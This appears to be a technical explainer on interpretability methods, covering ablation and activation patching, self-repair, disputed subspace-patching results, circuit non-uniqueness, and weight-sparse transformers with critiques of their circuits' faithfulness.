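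Every such test follows the same steps. A researcher picks some inputs, a part of the network and a number F that summarises the output. They replace the part's activation with another value, let the rest of the network run as usual, and calculate what Zhang and colleagues call the causal effect:

effect = F(with the replacement) − F(without it).

A large effect is evidence that the part matters to the output on those inputs. But a different replacement value, different inputs or a different F can change the result.

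### What should replace the missing activation?

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, usually picked at random. Suppose x1 in the absolute-value network takes the values −2, 0 and 2 equally often, so neuron a's average activation is 2/3.

| Replacement for a | y1 when x1 = 2 | y1 when x1 = −2 |
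|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| zero | 0 | 2 |
| mean | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| resampled | 0 or 2 | 2 or 4 |

Zero ablation correctly shows that *a* matters only for positive inputs. The other two methods also change the output for x1 = −2, where *a* was inactive, because they insert a signal that should not be there.

Zero is a bad replacement value for a neuron whose activation is never close to zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the small language model Qwen3-0.6B to pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons would pass the usual test for helping to recall capitals. But when Yavuz gave them the values they took on questions about other countries, the answers barely changed.

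The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. They seem to work much like the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. The model depends on them, but they show no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. Comparing the group with random neurons could not have revealed this.

### Copying an activation from another run

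Activation patching takes three runs of the network, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activation of one part.
2. In the corrupted run, the model completes "The Colosseum is in", which gives a baseline.
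3. In the patched run, the model completes the Colosseum sentence again, but with the stored activation in place of the part's own.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part carried information about the landmark's location. Researchers usually measure this effect with the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. A difference of 3.5 means the model assigns "Paris" about 33 times the probability of "Rome", because e^3.5 ≈ 33.

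Patching can only detect parts whose activations differ between the two runs. Both sentences above are completed by a city, so patching would probably not detect a part that makes the model name a city rather than a person. A corrupted sentence on an unrelated subject would reveal that part, along with many others that have nothing to do with landmarks.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a part is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can also patch corrupted activations into the clean run, which tests whether the answer survives without the part's normal value. The two tests can give different results when the network has other parts that can do the same job.

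### A part with a backup

Suppose that the absolute-value network has a spare pair of neurons, a′ and b′, with the same weights as a and b. Its only task is to decide whether x1 differs from 0, where x1 is always −2, 0 or 2. It answers "yes" if

y1 = a + b + a′ + b′

is greater than 1.

| Neurons held at zero | y1 for x1 = −2, 0, 2 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 0, 4 | 3 of 3 |
| a and b | 2, 0, 2 | 3 of 3 |
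| a′ and b′ | 2, 0, 2 | 3 of 3 |
| all four | 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 3 |

Removing either copy alone changes none of the network's decisions, so a researcher who ablated one copy at a time would conclude that neither matters. With both removed, the network gives the same answer to every input and can't do the task. Testing combinations of parts solves this problem in a network this small, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs alone.

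You can see both copies in the weights, since their connections are identical. But you can't tell from the weights whether either copy is spare, because that depends on the inputs. If x1 were always −0.75, 0 or 0.75, the full network would still be right every time, with y1 at 1.5 whenever x1 isn't 0. With one copy removed, y1 would be 0.75 for those inputs and the network would get them wrong. Both copies would then be necessary, even though the weights hadn't changed.

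The direction of patching matters here too. Copying a from a run with x1 = 2 into a run with x1 = 0 raises y1 from 0 to 2 and changes the decision, so this test finds a, and it finds a′ in the same way. Copying a from the x1 = 0 run into the x1 = 2 run lowers y1 only from 4 to 2, and the decision stays the same. Nainani also warns that copying corrupted activations into a clean run tends to miss neurons in networks with redundancy. Neither direction finds b or b′ with these two inputs, because both neurons are 0 in both runs.

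Measuring y1 instead of the decision would have exposed the copies, because removing one halves y1. But a network can hide even that. Suppose that a further neuron computes

z = ReLU((a′ + b′) − (a + b))

and the output is y1 = a + b + z. Normally the two copies cancel and z is 0. If a researcher removes a and b, then z rises to |x1| and y1 stays exactly the same. Removing a′ and b′ also changes nothing. The second copy is now a true backup, which affects the output only when the first copy is missing.

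### Self-repair in language models

Something similar happens in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight model as it completed factual statements, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its ablation effect is how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

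For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would predict. It should do at least as much, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some later layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and these lowered it less after the ablation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, can't explain this compensation because this model was trained without it.

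Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, self-repair was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

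Self-repair doesn't always mean that another part has taken over the job. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides its shared values by a number S that measures their overall size. Removing a head often makes those values smaller. If S falls to S′, then

change in the score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the old score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Rescaling also depends on the replacement value. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, S fell in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

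A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a part does nothing in the intact model. A large effect is more informative, but it can also be misleading, as with the neurons whose activations are constant.

### Can a part do more than the whole?

Because a function may lie along a direction rather than in single neurons, researchers also patch directions. If h is the activation in the run they are changing, h* is the activation in the other run, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

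h + ((h* − h) · v) v.

One popular way to choose v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it so that patching produces the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass this test even if the network normally makes no use of it. Their smallest example has one input, three hidden neurons with no fixed function, and one output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, and y = 2h2 + h3.

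The network copies its input through h3. Neuron h1 varies with the input but is not connected to the output, while h2 is connected to the output but never varies.

Suppose that x is 1 in one run and 5 in another. Patching h3 from the second run into the first changes y from 1 to 5, as it should. But patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h1 and h2, also changes y to 5. It changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the difference in h1 to activate h2, which is always zero when the network runs normally. The problem would be visible in a drawing of the weights, because h1 has no line to the output and h2 has none from the input.

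Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. This task is called indirect object identification and is a common test case for patching. To make the model choose the wrong name, they copied in activations from a version of the sentence with the first two names swapped. In the table, 0% means no change in the logit difference, and 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name.

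| Values copied | Neurons in layer 8 | Shared values after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| all of them | −8% | 123.6% |
| the direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| that direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the shared values, all three interventions work about equally well, so the model probably uses this direction. For the neurons, copying everything pushes the model slightly towards the right answer, but copying only one direction pushes it strongly towards the wrong one. Most of that effect depends on the "disconnected part", which by itself cannot affect the output. The researchers identified this part from the weights. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 shared values, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect. When they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect,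 which is hard to explain if DAS finds only what the model has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that good directions also fail the test. In the three-neuron network, part of the h3 direction is disconnected too, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves y unchanged. When they removed that part, patching changed y only from 1 to 1.8.

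This calculation omits a step in which Makelov and colleagues rescale what remains of the direction to length 1 before patching. With that step, y reaches 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse, but rescaling improves it. However, the misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this tiny network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions.

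The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The direction with a score of 46.7% made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would also score about 50%. But the model usually gives the right name a much higher probability than that. A typical logit difference was 3.5, and reducing it by 46.7% would lower the odds on the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. As Makelov and colleagues say, three such shifts together would change the answer.

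Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only produces that one answer. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names and new wording.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally why patching part of a layer can seem to have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that if you split a layer's whole activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction separately add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole layer. In the three-neuron network the sum is exact. Patching h3 changes y by 4, patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes it by 4, and patching (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes it by −4,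 which adds up to the whole layer's effect of 4. Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole layer only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. This doesn't require the part to isolate anything more cleanly.

DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the last point before the output. Copying the whole activation there has the same effect as switching the input, but the direction DAS found had three times that effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess disappeared, and the same happened across fourteen models.

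They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation, which needs no training. By that standard, there is good reason to be suspicious of the neurons in layer 8. Caution is also warranted for the shared values, where the learned direction scored 140.7% and the whole activation 123.6%. The direction may well be real, but the extra 17 points are not evidence that it captures the names' positions better than the whole activation does.

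### Is there only one circuit to find?

Researchers often use patching or ablation to search for a circuit, a small set of a network's parts and connections that can carry out a task without the rest. If two searches find different circuits, it is hard to say which one a group of strongly connected neurons should match.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that could do the task with names. They trained a mask over the connections between the model's parts, with everything outside the mask set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from an earlier one. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and were right every time. They shared only 96 connections (4.1% of all those in either circuit), about twice the number expected by chance.

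These circuits may be less independent than their small overlap suggests. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained. Either the shared connections are essential or the remaining parts of the model interfere. The first explanation has some support, since connections common to several circuits gave over 90% accuracy when only 11 of them were left, and three of those alone gave 86.7%.

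Chen and colleagues reply that even these three are not indispensable. When they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, they found good circuits for each that avoided all three connections. They also cut the three connections in the full model:

| Core connections cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

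These results need a more complicated explanation than two spare copies, even though cutting one connection at a time finds nothing, as in the backup example. The three connections form a chain from the input through an early layer and an attention head to the output. In a simple chain, the first cut would break the path and a second would add little. The damaged model's 31% accuracy is also below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tends to prefer the wrong name.

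The low overlap is good evidence that a circuit diagram is not unique, but weaker evidence that the model has many separate mechanisms for one task. As with the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, the training may have created some of these solutions.

Searches without a trained mask are unstable too. ACDC, for example, goes through the connections and removes those that make little difference. Chen and colleagues found that its circuits depended on the arbitrary order in which it visited the attention heads. Its circuits averaged 353 connections when it replaced the removed connections' values with values from other inputs, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping the examples for others with the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit.

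The results also depend on the size of the parts that make up a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole layers and attention heads were consistent across examples of a task, but that circuits for different tasks used largely the same parts. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

Yavuz's other experiment avoided the problem of checking parts one at a time by testing every subset of a group of neurons. The models had to answer two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (the main character is Simba, and the answer is Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is.

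| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Of those, questions where two separate subsets each did so | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Smallest subset that worked for *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Patching twelve random neurons never changed the model's preferred answer. But the chosen neurons were not entirely specific to the intermediate step. Copying in their activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect probably comes from disrupting the model's computation.

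Separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a logit difference below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs another test. But it makes sense, because a smaller change in the logits is enough to change an uncertain answer. In the backup example, copying either a or a′ from x1 = 2 into a run with x1 = 0 is enough to pass a threshold of 1, but passing a threshold of 3 would require copying both. Whether only one set of neurons works can therefore depend on the threshold, even when the weights stay the same.

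### Do visible modules make patching easier?

In Nainani's digit networks, patching found much more faithful circuits after BIMT than after ordinary training, but L1 alone gave most of that gain. Nainani copied each neuron's activation from a clean run (an 8 for circles, a 4 for lines) into a corrupted run (a 3 or a 9), and kept the neurons in each layer that brought the output scores closest to those of the clean run. His full results cover all five kinds of training that Liu and colleagues compared.

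The table shows the differences between the circuit's scores and the full network's, so lower is better. The last two columns are for the circle task.

| Training | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Connections in the circuit | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.5% | 94.3 s |
| L1 + distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.8% | 94.3 s |
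| L1 + swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 3.7% | 94.8 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.4% | 93.8 s |

BIMT has the best figure in every column, and Nainani concludes that it significantly improves both the quality of the circuits and the efficiency of the search. But even for circles, where BIMT's lead over L1 is clearest, its circuit classified the digits only slightly more accurately than the L1 circuit (97.0% against 96.1%).

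The ranges in the table also understate the uncertainty. Nainani calculated them by testing the same trained networks on different samples of digits, so they don't include the variation between training runs. Comparing the L1 networks with and without swaps gives a rough idea of that variation, because they should be much the same apart from the order of their neurons. Their scores differ by 0.39 for circles and 0.31 for lines, in opposite directions. BIMT's lead over L1 is larger than the corresponding difference for circles, but far smaller for lines.

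Modularity is also hard to separate from sparsity in these results. In a sparse network, only a few neurons in each layer have much effect, so a circuit made of the best ones leaves out little that matters, whether or not those neurons form modules. Penalties on weights may also make a network's output scores smaller, which would shrink the differences between scores even if the circuits were no better. A fairer test would compare equally sparse networks that differ in modularity and measure each difference relative to the size of the scores.

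The search in the BIMT network was only 1.7% faster than in the dense network for circles and 2.3% faster for lines. That gain is small given the extra memory and training time that swaps require, although the distance penalty alone added comparatively little of either. The trained BIMT network was also slightly slower than the L1 network, taking 65.8 seconds instead of 64.7 to classify 500,000 images.

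A large saving in search time was unlikely because the search patched every neuron in every network and made no use of the modules. A researcher who could see the modules might instead patch each one as a whole, then test single neurons only in the modules that mattered. Patching time grows in proportion to the number of parts tested, so this could save much more than 2%. It would also test directly whether the visible modules are useful guides to function, but Nainani did not try it.

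## Can language models be trained so that their weights can be read?

In Nainani's digit networks, sparse weights helped patching more than visible modules did. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took sparsity much further in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code with nearly all of the weights at exactly zero. Their method aims for parts with few connections rather than groups that stand out in a drawing. Unlike BIMT, it doesn't give neurons positions or penalise long connections.

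### Zeroing nearly every weight

After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep the same share in every matrix and usually lower it gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Training continues to update the weights that were set to zero, so a weight can become nonzero again if one update makes it larger than the smallest weight its matrix is keeping.

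These zeros are exact, so a missing line in a drawing always means a missing connection. Each neuron can also read from and write to only a few of the values that the layers share, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the main advantage as certainty that interactions are sparse and "have no interference weights". That seems slightly too strong, since a nonzero weight could still be unhelpful on some inputs. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in the more complex circuits were often still spread across several parts that also had other functions.

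Alongside their sparse weights, the models have a dense table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights do not have to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Finding a circuit for each task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

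For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They trained a mask over the model's smallest parts, such as single neurons and single channels of an attention head, with a penalty that grew with the number of parts kept. They fixed everything outside the mask at its average activation over the training text. The circuit usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

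At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Some of this reduction is automatic, because two parts chosen at random from a sparse model are probably not connected, so a circuit with the same number of parts would have fewer connections. Having fewer connections still makes a circuit easier to read, but the sparse model's circuits don't necessarily have one-sixteenth as many parts.

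For a model of fixed total size, zeroing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

### How a model closes a quotation

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues describe closes strings. It has 12 parts and 9 connections, and they drew all of them.

The circuit begins with two neurons in the first layer. One detects quotes by responding to an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other identifies the type of quote, since it is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer then brings this information to the end of the string.

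An attention head gives each earlier token a key and a value, and gives the current token a query. If the query is q and token i has key kᵢ and value vᵢ, then, leaving out a fixed scaling, the head outputs

Σᵢ shareᵢ vᵢ, where shareᵢ = e^(q kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q kⱼ).

In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. Suppose the query is 1, the opening quote has a key of 5, and ten other tokens have keys of 0. The quote then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94, which is enough to choose the matching closing quote.

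The query appears to be constant, which makes the explanation simpler. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value on all kinds of training text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed it. So a constant accounts for most of what the query does, but apparently not everything. Only some of the circuit's parts had a single clear meaning across all the training text.

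### A prediction about long lists

In a harder task, the model has to end a list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found works in three steps:

1. Every opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far, and the model treats the result as the depth of nesting.
3. A second head compares this average with a threshold, and the model predicts two brackets if the average is high enough.

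An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the circuit classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. In a context of ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the circuit classifies both correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its two brackets give only 0.1, and the circuit classifies it as flat.

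Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then observed it in the full model. On long nested lists, the model closed one bracket instead of two, and the failures correlated with the strength of the value that stores the average. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

This prediction is probably the best evidence in the study that reading a circuit can reveal something true about the whole model. A circuit that merely happened to give the right answers would not be expected to predict the model's mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count in a similar way, but also means that someone could have found the weakness just by trying long lists.

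The description of this circuit simplifies the model. An attention layer between the two main steps mostly amplifies the average, so Gao and colleagues removed it and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. To justify this, they replaced the layer's contribution in the full model with a multiple of the earlier signal. The loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

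### How much of this was reading?

Gao and colleagues found each of these circuits with a search that ran the model many times on examples of the task, not by looking through the weights. They then removed unnecessary parts by hand and tested their descriptions of the remaining parts with activation patching. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and they did this for only three of the 20 tasks, choosing ones whose circuits looked simple.

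The researchers hope that people will eventually start from the weights and follow the connections without first choosing a task. To see how realistic this is, they counted all the connections between each circuit's main parts and the rest of the model.

| Circuit | Main parts | Connections to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 | 100 |
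| Closing a nested list | 6 | 283 |

The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 connections. Someone tracing it from the weights alone would have to work out that the other 32 are irrelevant to closing strings, which seems feasible. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about this circuit but doubtful about the others. The count for nested lists leaves out another 59 parts with 1,217 connections.

Even a partial reading of a circuit can be useful. Gao and colleagues did not explain every part of the variable circuit, but they could see two of its steps in the connections. When code creates a variable called "current", one attention head copies the name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a later head finds that copy and retrieves the type from there.

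### What does it cost?

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Much of the problem is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights at scattered positions don't form such blocks. On one common processor, the units that work on solid blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Training also has to calculate updates for the zero weights, because any of them might become nonzero again.

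Better software could recover some of this loss, but Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match dense ones in efficiency or the best models in ability. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed both problems as unsolved in 2026. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the efficiency loss by splitting the weights of a finished dense model into sparse factors.

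OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that, even in the small models, "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted".

### Do the circuits describe the whole model?

A circuit is faithful if it gives the same answers as the full model and computes them in the same way. As evidence that their circuits are faithful, Gao and colleagues show that each one can do its task when the rest of the model is fixed at its average activations, and that the model does the task badly without the circuit.

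The researchers admit that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under this standard, it should be possible to swap any two activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, and to replace any activation it treats as irrelevant with its value on any other text. The circuits did not fully pass the first test, and early results suggested that the second would be much harder to pass than mean ablation.

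Mean ablation does detect some parts of the model that patching would miss. In the task about a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would not reveal the parts that copy the name.

The most detailed criticism is *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026). Drori trained two-layer sparse models on short English stories and used a close copy of the original method to search for circuits. The main result mostly held up. The three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two pronoun tasks, and two of the three did on a question-mark task, though by less. Drori counted parts instead of connections, so these reductions were not just an automatic effect of having fewer weights.

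But he also found that the search can produce circuits the model does not use. In one test, he changed a pronoun task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No sensible model of English would do this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 parts, so a small circuit is still some evidence that the model uses it, but weaker evidence than it looks.

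In other cases, a circuit performed a real task, but not in the way the full model did. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of a sentence to the person's name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, which still worked because its remaining values were close to zero except on names. Some neurons also changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit.

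All the weights in these circuits are the model's own, so a diagram of them would show each connection accurately. But removing the other parts of the model changes the activations of those that remain, so the values passed along these connections are not the ones in the full model.

Drori's clearest example involves sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". He searched for circuits using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders. Two rules then give the right pronoun:

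- match the gender of the first name
- choose the opposite gender to the second name

If both names are male, the first rule correctly gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right 81% of the time when the names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of those circuits followed only the second rule. Someone who read one of them carefully would have explained the model's behaviour on the original sentences but been wrong about how the model worked.

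### Why can a wrong circuit score so well?

One reason is that a transformer divides its shared values by their overall size, which also accounts for some self-repair. Suppose 20 parts each add 0.1 in favour of the right answer and the overall size is 10. After the division, together they contribute 2/10 = 0.2. If a circuit keeps only five of those parts but the overall size falls to 2, they contribute 0.5/2 = 0.25, which is more than all 20 did in the full model.

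When Drori held these divisors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Holding the divisors fixed still didn't reliably make the circuits faithful, since it improved their answers for names of the same gender in one model but worsened them in another.

Zhang found that this step can also bias comparisons between models. His search for circuits in vision transformers prevented the divisors from falling below their normal values. When he removed that limit, chance-corrected agreement between circuits and their models fell from 0.78 to 0.63 in the unpruned network, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 in one with 90% of its weights removed. Removing the limit therefore made the sparser network's circuits look better than the unpruned network's. The search that Gao and colleagues used has no such limit, so their 16-fold figure may be partly due to the method.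 Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a more faithful search.

In his own comparison, Zhang found no reduction in the number of parts, but he removed weights only after training. He conjectures that training with few weights can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning afterwards only thins out a computation that is already organised.

One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that setting parts to zero had given smaller circuits than setting them to their average, having generally found the opposite in their own experiments. Drori used zeros throughout the rest of his work. He agrees that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have had about 100 parts. Another commenter proposed a tougher test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded parts to switch off and which to leave running. This should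 expose circuits that depend on a lucky combination of removals, since a faithful circuit should keep working whatever the adversary chooses.

Drori stresses that his results show a flaw in the search, not in sparse training. The results also don't refute the two circuits whose workings Gao and colleagues checked most closely. The prediction about long lists held in the full model, a kind of test that Drori's misleading circuits failed. The objection applies more strongly to the 16-fold figure, because nobody checked every circuit behind that average in the same way. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with trained masks in GPT-2.

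### Describing one weight at a time

A search for circuits begins with a task, and the choice of examples can mislead it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, begin with a single weight and look for the kinds of text on which it matters. Their procedure is automatic:

1. They set the weight to zero and run the model on a large sample of text, with and without the change.
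2. At each position, they measure how far the predictions moved, using Σ p log(p/p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities of each next token before and after.
3. They collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change and show them to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side.
4. The language model writes up to 100 short computer programs, each of which tries to identify the positions where the weight matters.
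5. They score each program and keep the best one.

To score a program, they compare the model's normal loss, L, with its loss when the weight is zero everywhere, L₀. They then restore the weight only at the positions that the program picks out and call the new loss L₁. The share of the damage that this repairs is

recovery = (L₀ − L₁)/(L₀ − L).

They then restore the weight at all the other positions instead, calculate the same share, and call it the inverse. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

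Suppose that zeroing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it at the positions the program picks lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight must score at least 0.75 to pass, and the program may pick at most half of all positions. A program that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

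One weight in the OpenAI model scored almost perfectly with a program that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from", which Python uses to load other code. Restoring the weight only at those words repaired all the damage, while restoring it everywhere else repaired none.

### Do the descriptions hold up on new text?

With 100 attempts per weight, some programs will fit the original text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the best program for each weight on text the language model had not seen. They count a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score over ten new samples is high enough and clearly above what they would expect from an uninterpretable weight.

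They studied two sparse models, one from OpenAI and one from Drori, and two dense models for comparison. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Robust over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

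Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same stories. The sparse model's rate was about 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text, but more than six times the dense model's on the robust measure. The robust measure excluded many of the dense models' apparent successes, which were coincidences in the original text.

Individual weights in dense models also tend to matter less, which makes their effects harder to measure. This doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights were robustly interpretable.

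Using a different language model to write the programs changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The programs could use only nearby tokens, so they could not express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". A better way to write descriptions might raise all the rates.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the "great majority" of weights in the sparse models have an explanation, because they count weights that are zero as explained. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, then 99.15% of all the weights count as explained. About 85% of the nonzero weights still lack a robust description.

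### What single weights reveal about a neuron

The descriptions can be more precise than a label for a whole neuron. In the OpenAI model, one neuron with nine nonzero incoming weights responds mainly to numbers. "Number detector" is a fair label for it, but several of the weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits.

A neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six increase the neuron's activation on verbs of speech, while others lower it on verbs of thought, on "would" and "could", or around punctuation. Not all of these descriptions passed the test, so the grouping is partly a matter of judgement.

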